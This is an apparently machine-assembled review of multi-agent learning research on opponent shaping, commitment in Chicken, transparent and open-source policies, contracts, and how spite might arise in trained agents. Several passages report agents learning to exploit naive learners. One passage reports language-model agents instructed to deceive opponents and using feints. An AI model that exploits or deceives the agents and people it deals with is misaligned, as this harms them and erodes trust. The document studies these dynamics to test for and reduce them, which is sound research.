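In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, two players who swerve get 3 each, and two who go straight crash and get nothing. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner by going straight until it started swerving. Against each other, they kept crashing and earned 0.06 and 0.26. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

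DUOS played Chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, and it also failed to yield, earning 0.11 per round against M-FOS. When Lee and colleagues trained the rule on Chicken, DUOS yielded and both agents earned more. Its reward rose to 0.98 per round, and the M-FOS agent's rose from about 0.3 to 3.9.

The rule was never trained on Chicken. Its failure to swerve may carry over from the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the better immediate reply to a defector, though an observer might call it spite or a commitment never to back down. Not swerving did have a strategic benefit, because an opponent trained specifically to exploit each rule gained far more from the one that yielded.

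The tournament is less informative about the newest methods, because not all of them had working entries. Lee and colleagues checked each baseline against its original paper before entering it.

- They could not reproduce the published results for Advantage Alignment or for a related method, LOQA, and excluded both.
- SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma, so they entered it with a flag.
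- COALA-PG had no released code. Their reconstruction matched one experiment in its paper but not another, and they entered it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it came last.
- Reciprocator, which rewards itself for influencing its opponent's returns, passed its prisoner's dilemma check only with the released code, not with the formula in its paper. They flagged its Coin Game result because the check there was uninformative and the games were probably too short for its method to work.
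- They flagged M-FOS in the Coin Game for doing better than its paper reported.

DUOS ranked first on average over the five games, but it came first in only one of them, the prisoner's dilemma. The ranking covers only methods that Lee and colleagues could run, and it does not include in-context co-player inference.

Copies of DUOS treated each other very differently from how they treated the naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole lifetime and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Copies from separate training runs behaved similarly, so cooperation did not require identical agents.

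The way the rule was trained may explain this cooperation. In games between copies, the program credited both with the average of their two returns. This added no concern for others to the objective, because in a symmetric game the average is also what one copy can expect to earn. However, as with Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks, a more selfish version never played against a more cooperative one in these games.

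A version of M-FOS provides a cleaner test. It trained two agents from separate starting points, each on its own reward. They first played against naive learners, then increasingly against each other until they had no other opponents. They came close to full cooperation from the first match. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners had some of the lowest scores against copies of themselves. Agents in both versions could see their opponent's policy, so the difference seems to come from whom they played in training.

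Self-interest can therefore produce reciprocity towards equals and exploitation of naive learners, with no change in what the agent values. A naive learner adopts whatever behaviour is currently rewarded, so a shaper can reward it for cooperating and then gradually withdraw the reward. Another shaper can respond to that withdrawal by reducing the first shaper's own reward. M-FOS and SHAPER show in Chicken that an agent has to learn this response too. An agent that has only met opponents that give way may treat its equals as naive, and both will do worse as a result.

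## Agents that can bind themselves or read each other's policies

Two shapers that meet in Chicken can keep crashing because neither gives way. One of them could end the standoff by committing to go straight, but the other has no reason to respond unless it knows about the commitment. Further training also tends to undo the commitment, since a naive learner that keeps crashing starts to swerve.

In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who swerves earns 3 if the other player also swerves and 1 otherwise. A player who goes straight earns 4 if the other swerves and 0 otherwise. The best reply is therefore the opposite of the other player's move. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each swerves half the time.

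| Situation | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player commits | 2 | 2 |
| The first visibly commits to going straight | 4 | 1 |
| The first commits, but the second doesn't know | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both commit to going straight | 0 | 0 |
| Each commits to swerving only if the other has made the same commitment | 3 | 3 |

A player who makes a hidden commitment gains nothing and lowers the other player's payoff by 1.5. A visible commitment benefits the player who makes it only if the other player hasn't made one too, so deciding whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. If both decide at the same time, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3 on average, less than the 2 each would earn if commitment were impossible. The conditional commitment in the last row avoids this problem, but it requires each player to check what the other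 has committed to.

### Visible policies

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) let agents predict each other's moves within a single round of a game. An agent either responds to its prediction of the opponent's move or moves without predicting. Because the opponent may be predicting too, the chain of predictions could go on forever, so Hutter required each agent to move without predicting at least 0.1% of the time. The agents learn how often to predict and how to respond to the prediction, updating their policies after every round.

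In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 30 each, two defectors got 10 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 40 while the cooperator got nothing. Naive learners always ended up defecting, even though they could predict each other. Pairs of LOLA learners cooperated almost every time if they assumed that the opponent learned about three times as fast as it really did. They had learned something like tit-for-tat, but responded to the partner's predicted move instead of its last one.

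Hutter also started naive learners close to this policy. They cooperated at first, but cooperation declined after a few hundred updates, even though they could see each other's policies. Against a partner that nearly always mirrors the predicted move, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more reward than mirroring, because it avoids occasional retaliation. Each learner came to rely less on its predictions, which gave its partner less reason to cooperate. LOLA learners with the same starting policies kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates, because their learning rule accounted for how the partner would respond.

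Chicken gave a different result. Hutter set the payoff for a crash at −30 for each player and kept the other payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma. When two naive learners played, one always went straight and the other always swerved, for an average payoff of 20. Hutter then paired two learners that used SOS, the method from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, and had one assume a higher learning rate for its opponent than the other did. That learner stopped using its predictions and went straight almost every time. Its opponent learned to swerve, and the learner that went straight earned close to 40. Hutter compares this to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

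When both learners assumed the faster rate, they averaged about 20, roughly what naive learners get. With simplified versions of LOLA and SOS and very high assumed rates, each agent expected the other to yield, and both went straight.

The winning SOS learner has nearly learned to commit to going straight. Hutter's program made the agent's policy visible, but the agent learned by itself to ignore its opponent's move. However, once the opponent swerves, going straight is also the best reply, so the agent has no incentive to swerve. A stricter test would pair the trained agent with a player that never swerves, let the agent keep learning, and measure how long it continues to go straight.

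In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, a responder can learn a commitment to rejecting unequal offers that an observer could mistake for spite. A proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts an equal split but can reject an unequal one, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder learns to accept unequal splits increasingly often, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to accept them less often, because the proposer earns more by offering the equal split once the chance of acceptance falls below 5/8. Each rejection costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, but the responder can gain later if the proposer starts offering equal splits more often.

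### Seeing only how similar another policy is

An agent may not need to see another's whole policy. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), each agent sees a single, noisy number that measures how much the two policies differ. Suppose each agent chooses a threshold and cooperates only if the number does not exceed it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, so if both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

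In one of the games, a player gives its partner 3 by cooperating or itself 1 by defecting. If a player lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2. But the gap between the thresholds makes its partner defect 10% of the time, so the player loses 0.3. Exploiting the partner therefore leaves the player 0.1 worse off, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

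Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks in a more complex single-round prisoner's dilemma, where an action is a mathematical function and cooperating means matching a target. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns improving their own rewards. None of the 26 runs that started from random policies reached cooperation, because cooperating with similar partners raises a network's reward only if its partner also cooperates with similar partners.

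In another 28 runs, each network was first pretrained to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. It thereby learned to cooperate with similar policies and defect against different ones. Cooperation was almost complete after pretraining but soon weakened when the networks trained against each other. Partial cooperation remained at the end of 26 runs, and the average reward over all 28 was about −2.77.

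The researchers supplied both an accurate signal of how similar the networks were and a policy conditioned on it, and selfish training preserved only part of that policy. The networks could still change, but when one became less similar to its partner, the partner immediately cooperated less. The similarity measure depends on what the networks do, not on their rewards, so two selfish agents with very different policies would be rated as dissimilar.

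Similarity signals can also induce cooperation between language models, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). The paper defines an equilibrium that depends on a similarity score and is the same as the Nash equilibrium when the score is 0. In two of the paper's games, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium once the score exceeds a threshold, which is 1/2 in one game and 2/3 in the other. Language-model agents can be similar without being identical, because identical agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, supporting software and prompt.

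### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect against it.

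A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects if its opponent's code differs even trivially. DupocBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two DupocBots also cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. Neither program rules out mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium of the open-source game.

Letting agents read each other's code doesn't settle who should yield in Chicken either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. A player in Chicken can secure a payoff of 1 by swerving, so programs can sustain payoffs of 3 each, but also 4 for one player and 1 for the other.

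Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names hidden and 84.2% with nearly every name in the code replaced by a random string. The task tests whether a model can follow code, but not whether it can predict how a program would treat a defector.

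In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game. Each program played ten rounds, after which the agents could read each other's code and write new programs. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The agents told to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

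The game ran each program exactly as submitted, which bound the agent that wrote it for ten rounds. Agents chose what to commit to but did not have to resist changing their minds during play. The model's weights stayed fixed, so its choices came from earlier training, the instructions and what it had seen of the game so far. Opponents could read an agent's code but not its instructions, so they could not distinguish a deceptive agent from a cooperative one that wrote the same program.

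### A fixed policy that shapes learners

A player can also discover a commitment through its effects, as the Learner did when Lerer and Peysakhovich froze its Teacher. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find the best policy to freeze. They kept the agent's policy fixed while a naive learner made 50 updates against it. They then adjusted the policy to increase the agent's total return over 50 such updates and started again with a new random learner, repeating this process 10,000 times.

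The trained policy was compared with simple strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always being selfish, in 12 two-action games. It only matched the best alternative in 11 of them, but in the prisoner's dilemma it did significantly better than every alternative, including a LOLA agent. A version that used only the results of play, without access to how the learner worked, showed the same pattern. An agent can therefore find a useful commitment from experience, without seeing the other player's preferences or policy.

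Balaguer and colleagues also tested the method on people. People in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and an agent divided the proceeds with the goal of maximising the group's average payoff. The agent's trained rule led to higher payoffs than four simpler rules did, first with artificial learners and then with 236 groups of people. About 39% of the responses in the human experiment were random moves that stood in for people who had dropped out, and the researchers excluded these moves from the analysis.

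These agents learned which commitment to make, but the program prevented them from breaking it. Without that restriction, an agent could start exploiting a learner as soon as the learner cooperated, as M-FOS does.

### Contracts

A contract can bind a player to one action without fixing the rest of its policy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied contracts in Gifting, a game for three players who start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or throws it away. The player with the most chips at the end gets a reward of 1, and tied players split it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players who trade chips get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each would prefer to receive chips without giving any back.

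Three independent learners quickly learned never to give. When a bot replaced one of them and copied the gifts of another, the learner being copied began to give. A learner could therefore learn to cooperate with a reciprocator, but the three did not learn to reciprocate on their own.

Hughes and colleagues then let players offer a contract at each step, naming a partner and an action for each of the two. If two offers matched, the program blocked every other action for both players, so the agents learned which contracts to make but could not break them. Two agents with this option consistently formed an alliance against a third without it. When all three could make contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

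A milder version let agents break a contract but took 1 from their reward if they failed to carry out the promised action within six steps. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break many contracts, so they would normally learn never to sign any. To prevent this, the researchers made agents offer randomly chosen contracts with a probability of at least 50% during training. The agents learned to keep most of their promises, though the penalty made keeping a promise the better choice at the time. They still signed contracts to trade when tested without the forced random offers. They gave fewer chips than under the binding version, probably because some agents still broke contracts.

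### Promised transfers

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used contracts that change agents' rewards without restricting their actions. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can reject it. If everyone accepts, the program transfers reward between them according to the terms, so no one can break the contract.

One example contract applies to the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, where a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Under the contract, any player who defects gives the other player 1.5.

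| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice, because a player gains 1 by defecting in the original game. Both players have a reason to sign, since they would otherwise defect and get −2 each.

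Groups of two, four and eight agents learned to use such contracts to reach the best joint result in a prisoner's dilemma. In Cleanup, contracts gave an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removed, and in Harvest they deducted up to 10 for picking an apple with few other apples nearby. Ordinary training sometimes failed in these games, so the researchers trained agents in two stages. Agents first learned to play under random contracts. Their playing behaviour was then frozen while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise everyone's total reward, except in two-player Harvest, where the agents rarely got in each other's way.

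A comparison with gifting shows the value of committing to transfer reward in advance. Gifting agents could give away as much reward as the contracts allowed but could not commit to doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, they made any gifts after both players had moved, when a selfish agent no longer had a reason to reward cooperation. They ended up at the same poor equilibrium as agents that could not transfer reward at all.

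The agents learned to propose and accept useful promises, but the researchers chose what kind of promise they could make, and the program enforced it. Contracts can also divide the gains unfairly. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. If more than one agent can propose contracts, the outcome may not be the best one for the group as a whole.

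Agents could instead promise each other a share of everything they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated how much agents can keep while still having a reason to cooperate whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better if s is below 60%. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if s is below 80%. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if each agent keeps less than 60%.

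At exactly 60%, the agent's reward weighs the two payoffs in the same proportions as if it placed a weight of 2/3 on its partner's payoff. However, an agent bound by the contract is still selfish, because the contract changes its material payoff, not how it values that payoff. Without the contract, it would defect in a single round, whereas an agent with a large enough social preference would still cooperate. Willis and colleagues find that agents in some large groups would have to share almost everything, and they do not settle how to enforce the promise.

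If one of these contracts makes cooperation the better choice whatever anyone else does, an agent that knows the terms doesn't need to see a selfish partner's policy to predict that it will cooperate. But in ordinary Chicken, knowing that the other player is selfish isn't enough to predict whether it will swerve.

A visible preference could supply that information, as it does in Alger and Weibull's hawk–dove game, where selfish players yield to a known hawk. None of these experiments tested this by showing agents each other's reward functions while hiding their policies and any binding agreement. Hutter's naive learners still defected in the prisoner's dilemma, even though they could predict each other's moves and so knew more than they could have learned from each other's incentives alone.

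## Tests for spite in trained agents

A player that keeps going straight in Chicken harms its opponent and itself when they crash, but the crashes alone don't show why it does so. It may expect the opponent to give way eventually, or it may want the opponent to lose. The reason is just as unclear when a trained agent fires a beam at another player, takes another player's coin or refuses to cooperate. An experimenter can narrow down the explanation by changing what the agent stands to gain and checking whether it still causes harm.

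| Explanation | What the agent gets | If the harm brought no material gain | If the game ended straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that pays | Resources the other player would have used | It stops | It stops, unless the gain is immediate |
| Punishment | Better behaviour from the other player later | It stops | It stops |
| Exploitation | Most of what the partner's cooperation produces | It stops | The agent takes one last gain and gives nothing back |
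| Spite | Nothing material | It continues | It continues |

In the Coin Game, taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from that player. If the experimenter replaced the point earned with a small penalty, a greedy player would leave the coin alone, but a spiteful one might still take it. An agent with a weight of −0.2 on the other player's payoff values that player's loss of 2 at 0.4, so it should accept any penalty below 0.4. Raising the penalty until the agent stops taking coins gives an estimate of its weight.

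Knowlton and Parker (1979), in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, use a narrower definition, in which a spiteful individual harms itself to harm another more. An agent that gave up 3 units of reward to take 2 from a rival would not count as spiteful.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness, the wish to harm wrongdoers whether or not the harm deters anyone. In a final round, a vengeful agent would still harm a partner that had defected but might spare one that had always cooperated, so a final-round test for spite needs both kinds of partner.

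An agent may also keep harming others out of habit. If it learned to fire at rivals because this led to more apples, it may go on firing after this no longer brings extra apples. The experimenter therefore has to let the agent keep learning in the altered game, with its subjective reward unchanged. A selfish agent should then stop firing, because firing now only reduces its reward, while a spiteful agent should continue.

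A group's total payoff is a poor substitute for these tests. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that a group of altruists can earn less than a selfish or even a spiteful group, though only at unstable equilibria.

### Harm from plain self-interest

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of selfish agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple collected gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a set time. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of steps. A hit brings no reward, so the only material reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

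Agents fired more often when apples reappeared slowly and when a player stayed out longer after being hit. Agents that gave more weight to future reward also attacked more readily, as expected if the benefit of an attack comes later. But even these agents didn't learn to attack when apples were very abundant, because apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them and removing a rival gained that agent nothing.

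Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues explain this by noting that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A more capable agent can therefore do more harm without its values changing.

A spiteful agent should react to abundance differently from a selfish one. Suppose that an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25, and that both players otherwise eat at the same rate. The attacker loses 5 steps of eating and the rival loses 25. With plenty of apples, a selfish agent has no reason to attack, but an agent that gives the rival's reward a weight below −0.2 still does. Researchers could run this test in existing versions of Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, studies policies written by language models in a version with 25-step removals.

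The beam in McKee and colleagues' games provides a more sensitive test, because a hit reduces the target's reward by 50 times as much as the user's. An agent choosing at random among the eight actions in HarvestPatch would fire about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode, which helps explain why selfish populations fined each other so heavily before they learned to stop. Firing there mainly lowered the user's own reward. In Gathering, where firing could bring an agent more apples, training nearly always made agents fire more if it changed their firing rate at all.

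A competitive agent should have kept firing in McKee and colleagues' games. With four other players, a hit lowers their average reward by 12.5, so a weight of −0.08 on that average is enough to offset the agent's own loss of 1. Adding a few agents with slightly negative weights would show whether the test can detect them.

### How relative scoring creates spite

Agents have a reason to harm each other at a cost if their success depends on doing better than others. Suppose a program scores each of n agents by its own payoff minus the average payoff of the rest:

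sᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. Each rival's payoff has a weight of −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two agents, −0.25 for five and about −0.02 for fifty. Harming a rival raises an agent's score if the rival loses more than n − 1 times what the agent pays. An action that benefits everyone equally leaves every score unchanged.

Training agents on this score gives them a spiteful preference. Selection can produce spiteful behaviour without that preference. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that players using a stable strategy in a finite population act "spitefully", raising their own payoffs and lowering their competitors'. The effect is stronger in smaller populations.

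A newcomer spreads if it earns more than the average resident, so it can gain an advantage by lowering that average. If n players meet in random pairs, each resident has a 1/(n − 1) chance of meeting the newcomer, so harming the newcomer's partner lowers the residents' average by 1/(n − 1) of the partner's loss. In a very large population, this effect is close to zero.

*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies this result to rivals who can accept a given division of a prize or fight over it. Fighting uses up resources, yet evolution leads players to reject some divisions that would leave both better off than a fight. They reject more of these divisions when the population is smaller.

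Their model can be solved by hand for equally strong players in a population of four. Each player spends a third of the prize on fighting and ends up with a sixth of it on average. Yet a player rejects any peaceful share below a third, whereas players who cared only about their own payoff would accept anything above a quarter. A player who rejects a share of 0.30 loses 0.13 of the prize on average, while its rival loses 0.53. The rival's loss is four times the player's, and in a population of four, harming a rival is worthwhile when that ratio exceeds three.

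This matters for population-based training, in which a program repeatedly replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Suppose 50 agents play in groups of five and can fine each other 50 at a cost of 1. If the program compares all 50 agents, a fine gains its user almost nothing, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If it compares agents only within their group, the fine lowers the others' average by 12.5 and leaves the user 11.5 better off relative to them. If the program keeps only the top scorer, agents have a particular reason to harm their strongest rival.

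Harmful behavior can spread among agents that cannot see each other's preferences. It can also spread when no agent prefers harm, because a program that copies policies can copy a harmful one even if every agent's reward is selfish.

### Spite in a network

Behavior that harms both an agent and its partner can also spread if harmful agents rarely meet each other. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that learn by reinforcement whom to meet. In their game, two "Social" players get 1 each. A "Spiteful" player gives up c, whatever its partner does, to reduce its partner's payoff by b, where b and c add up to 1. With b = 0.9, a Spiteful player facing a Social one gets 0.9 and its partner gets 0.1, while two Spiteful players get nothing.

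Each round, every agent visits another and becomes more likely to return if the visit brought a high reward. Occasionally, an agent copies the strategy of an agent it meets that has earned more per interaction. Social and Spiteful agents both learn to visit Social agents. Spiteful agents therefore mostly meet Social ones, a pattern called anti-correlated pairing, while Social agents get visits from both types.

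A simplified version of the model shows how spite can spread from a single agent. The Spiteful agent visits one Social agent and no agent visits it, so its average payoff is 0.9. Its victim can expect two other meetings, both with Social agents, for an average of (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.7. The victim then copies the Spiteful agent because that agent has the higher average. In this version, spite is expected to spread when the victim loses more than three times what the Spiteful agent gives up. In the full simulations, spite could spread from one agent to the entire population if the victim's loss was large enough relative to the Spiteful agent's.

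The result depends on agents comparing their average rewards. Spite died out when they compared totals instead, and in this example the victim's total is 2.1, compared with 0.9 for the Spiteful agent. A training program that ranks agents by average reward per match could therefore favour spite if the agents can choose their opponents.

This is evidence about selection more than about individual learning. Fulker and colleagues' agents learned only whom to visit, while the strategy of harming spread by imitation. An agent that learned from its own payoffs whether to harm would find that being Social earned 0.1 more in every meeting. The agents also had no preferences about others' payoffs, so the model doesn't show that a taste for harm would evolve.

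### Populations with antisocial rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, gave some agents antisocial rewards. Of the nine agent types, one was selfish, four were prosocial and four were antisocial. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the others. Agents saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

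| Antisocial type | What it finds rewarding |
|---|---|
| Anti-utilitarian | A low total payoff for the pair |
| Malicious deontological | Defecting against a partner that cooperated last time |
| Inequality-seeking | A large gap between the two payoffs, relative to their total |
| Aggressive | Defecting against anyone |

Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more in the game than prosocial ones. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well when most of the population was "deontological", meaning that those agents lost reward for defecting against a partner that had cooperated last time. The deontological agents learned to choose partners that defected, because they could not break their rule with such partners. But they kept cooperating, and their partners exploited them.

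Harmful agents benefited from meeting cooperators, as in the network study, but here the cooperators sought them out. The experiment didn't select among the types, but their earnings suggest that selection on material payoff would favour some antisocial rewards when prosocial agents choose partners badly.

Defection in a prisoner's dilemma isn't evidence of spite, so the game can't show whether Tennant and colleagues' agents were spiteful. The agents' rewards also differ from a simple negative weight on the partner's payoff. The aggressive and malicious agents are rewarded for an act whether or not it hurts anyone. The anti-utilitarian agent puts equal negative weight on its partner's payoff and its own, so it would reduce its own payoff even if nobody else were affected. The inequality-seeking agent is rewarded for harming a poorer partner but not a richer one. None of the agents maximised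 its own payoff minus its partner's.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues argue that spite deserves attention because preferences may last longer than other features of an AI system's behaviour. They focus on the goal a trained network pursues, which can differ from the reward used in training, and propose four ways training might select a spiteful goal.

Spite might act as a commitment device, because others may give in to an agent that they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. Theory supports this when preferences are visible and actions are strategic substitutes. In experiments, agents have gained by refusing to give way in Chicken, but those agents were selfish, and their learning rules anticipated how the opponent would respond. Macé and colleagues expect that other agents will often know too little about an AI's preferences to respond when developers make it less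 spiteful. That lack of information would also make spite less useful as a commitment.

Harming others may also raise an agent's score directly, for example if training keeps whichever agent does best. This is the best supported of the four routes, based on the theory of finite populations and the network simulations. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance. This removes one reason for harm that lowers an agent's own reward, but it doesn't prevent harm that raises it, such as the attacks in Gathering. It may not prevent negative weights either, since Dridi and Akçay's players evolved them in a population of 2,000, where fitness depended on a player's own material payoff.

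Third, agents might learn spite from people. If someone often retaliates without benefiting, an agent trained to imitate that person may acquire a goal of retaliation. In the experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed, people withheld cooperation from an extortionate program even though cooperating would have earned them more. An agent trained on those choices would learn to do the same, whether the people had acted out of fairness, anger or a mistaken view of the game. The studies of antisocial rewards and evolved weights don't test this possibility because none of them trained agents on human choices.

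Spite could also result from poor generalisation. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that cooperate because each would respond to a defection with harsh, permanent punishment. If no agent defects during training, no agent carries out the punishment, so training cannot correct it if it is excessive. The agents might also acquire a taste for punishment instead of learning when punishment benefits them. Lee and colleagues' rule for the prisoner's dilemma generalised badly to Chicken, but that rule was a strategy for a selfish objective. To test for a taste for punishment, an experimenter could have a partner defect once, in a round the agent knows is the last, and let the agent give up some of its own reward to harm the partner.

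Macé and colleagues acknowledge that such tests need more work, because developers may want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour in some circumstances. If a test counted every punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward as spite, it would also penalise useful deterrence.

### The missing experiment

No 2025 or 2026 experiment on learning agents appears to have let negative weights on others' payoffs evolve while agents could see each other's weights. Experimenters have set negative weights themselves, as with the envious agents that destroyed a richer player's apples and the antisocial preferences that Baker says made reputations more stable. Two recent studies come closer to such an experiment.

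Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated up to 450 prey and 50 predators that learned during their lives and passed their reward weights to their offspring. The weights set how rewarding an agent found eating, moving, being near prey and being near predators. Offspring did not inherit learned behaviour, and an agent's survival and reproduction depended on its energy.

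When food was scarcer, prey evolved more negative weights on being near other prey. This was not spite, because the weights applied to how close other prey were, not to how well they did. In one run, prey from a lineage with negative weights were more isolated and formed smaller groups than prey from a lineage with positive weights. Prey could not observe each other's weights.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), by contrast, each agent valued another's payoff in proportion to the share of genes they had in common. In one experiment, 64 agents with six genes each learned a separate response to every opponent. The agents could recognise opponents but not see their genotypes. They cooperated with an opponent when the fraction of genes they shared was greater than the payoff they gave up by cooperating divided by the payoff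 the opponent gained.

The experimenters chose a rule under which the lowest weight an agent could place on an opponent was 0, so no agent could be spiteful. Measuring relatedness against the population average would allow spite, which William Hamilton predicted could evolve towards individuals less related than average. Two agents in this population share about half their genes on average, so subtracting one half would give an agent a weight of −0.5 on an opponent with which it shared no genes.

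The missing experiment would compare visible and hidden weights in Bester and Güth's game, with random matching, in both small and large populations. The weights should be free to evolve to negative or positive values, say from −1 to 1. New agents should inherit the weights but not the learned policies, so each has to learn how to act on its preferences.

The table shows the weights that selection would favour in Bester and Güth's game if players meet in pairs and each newcomer is compared with the average resident. The predictions for six agents combine their game with Schaffer's result and appear in neither paper.

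| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights, very large population | 0 | 0 |
| Visible weights, very large population | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Hidden weights, six agents | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Visible weights, six agents | 0.07 | −0.35 |

An experimenter who ran only the k = −0.5 game could mistake the effect of a small population for the effect of visibility, since either alone produces a weight of −0.20. Running the k = 0.5 game as well would distinguish the two, because there visibility raises the weight and a small population lowers it.

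The evolved agents would then keep learning in a new game, with their reward weights fixed and hidden from their partners. Each could give up some of its own payoff to harm a partner whose behaviour never changes, and would get no payoff in return. An agent with a weight of −0.20 should give up as much as a fifth of the loss it causes, even though the harm can no longer intimidate anyone. A selfish agent that had harmed others only to make them yield should learn to stop.
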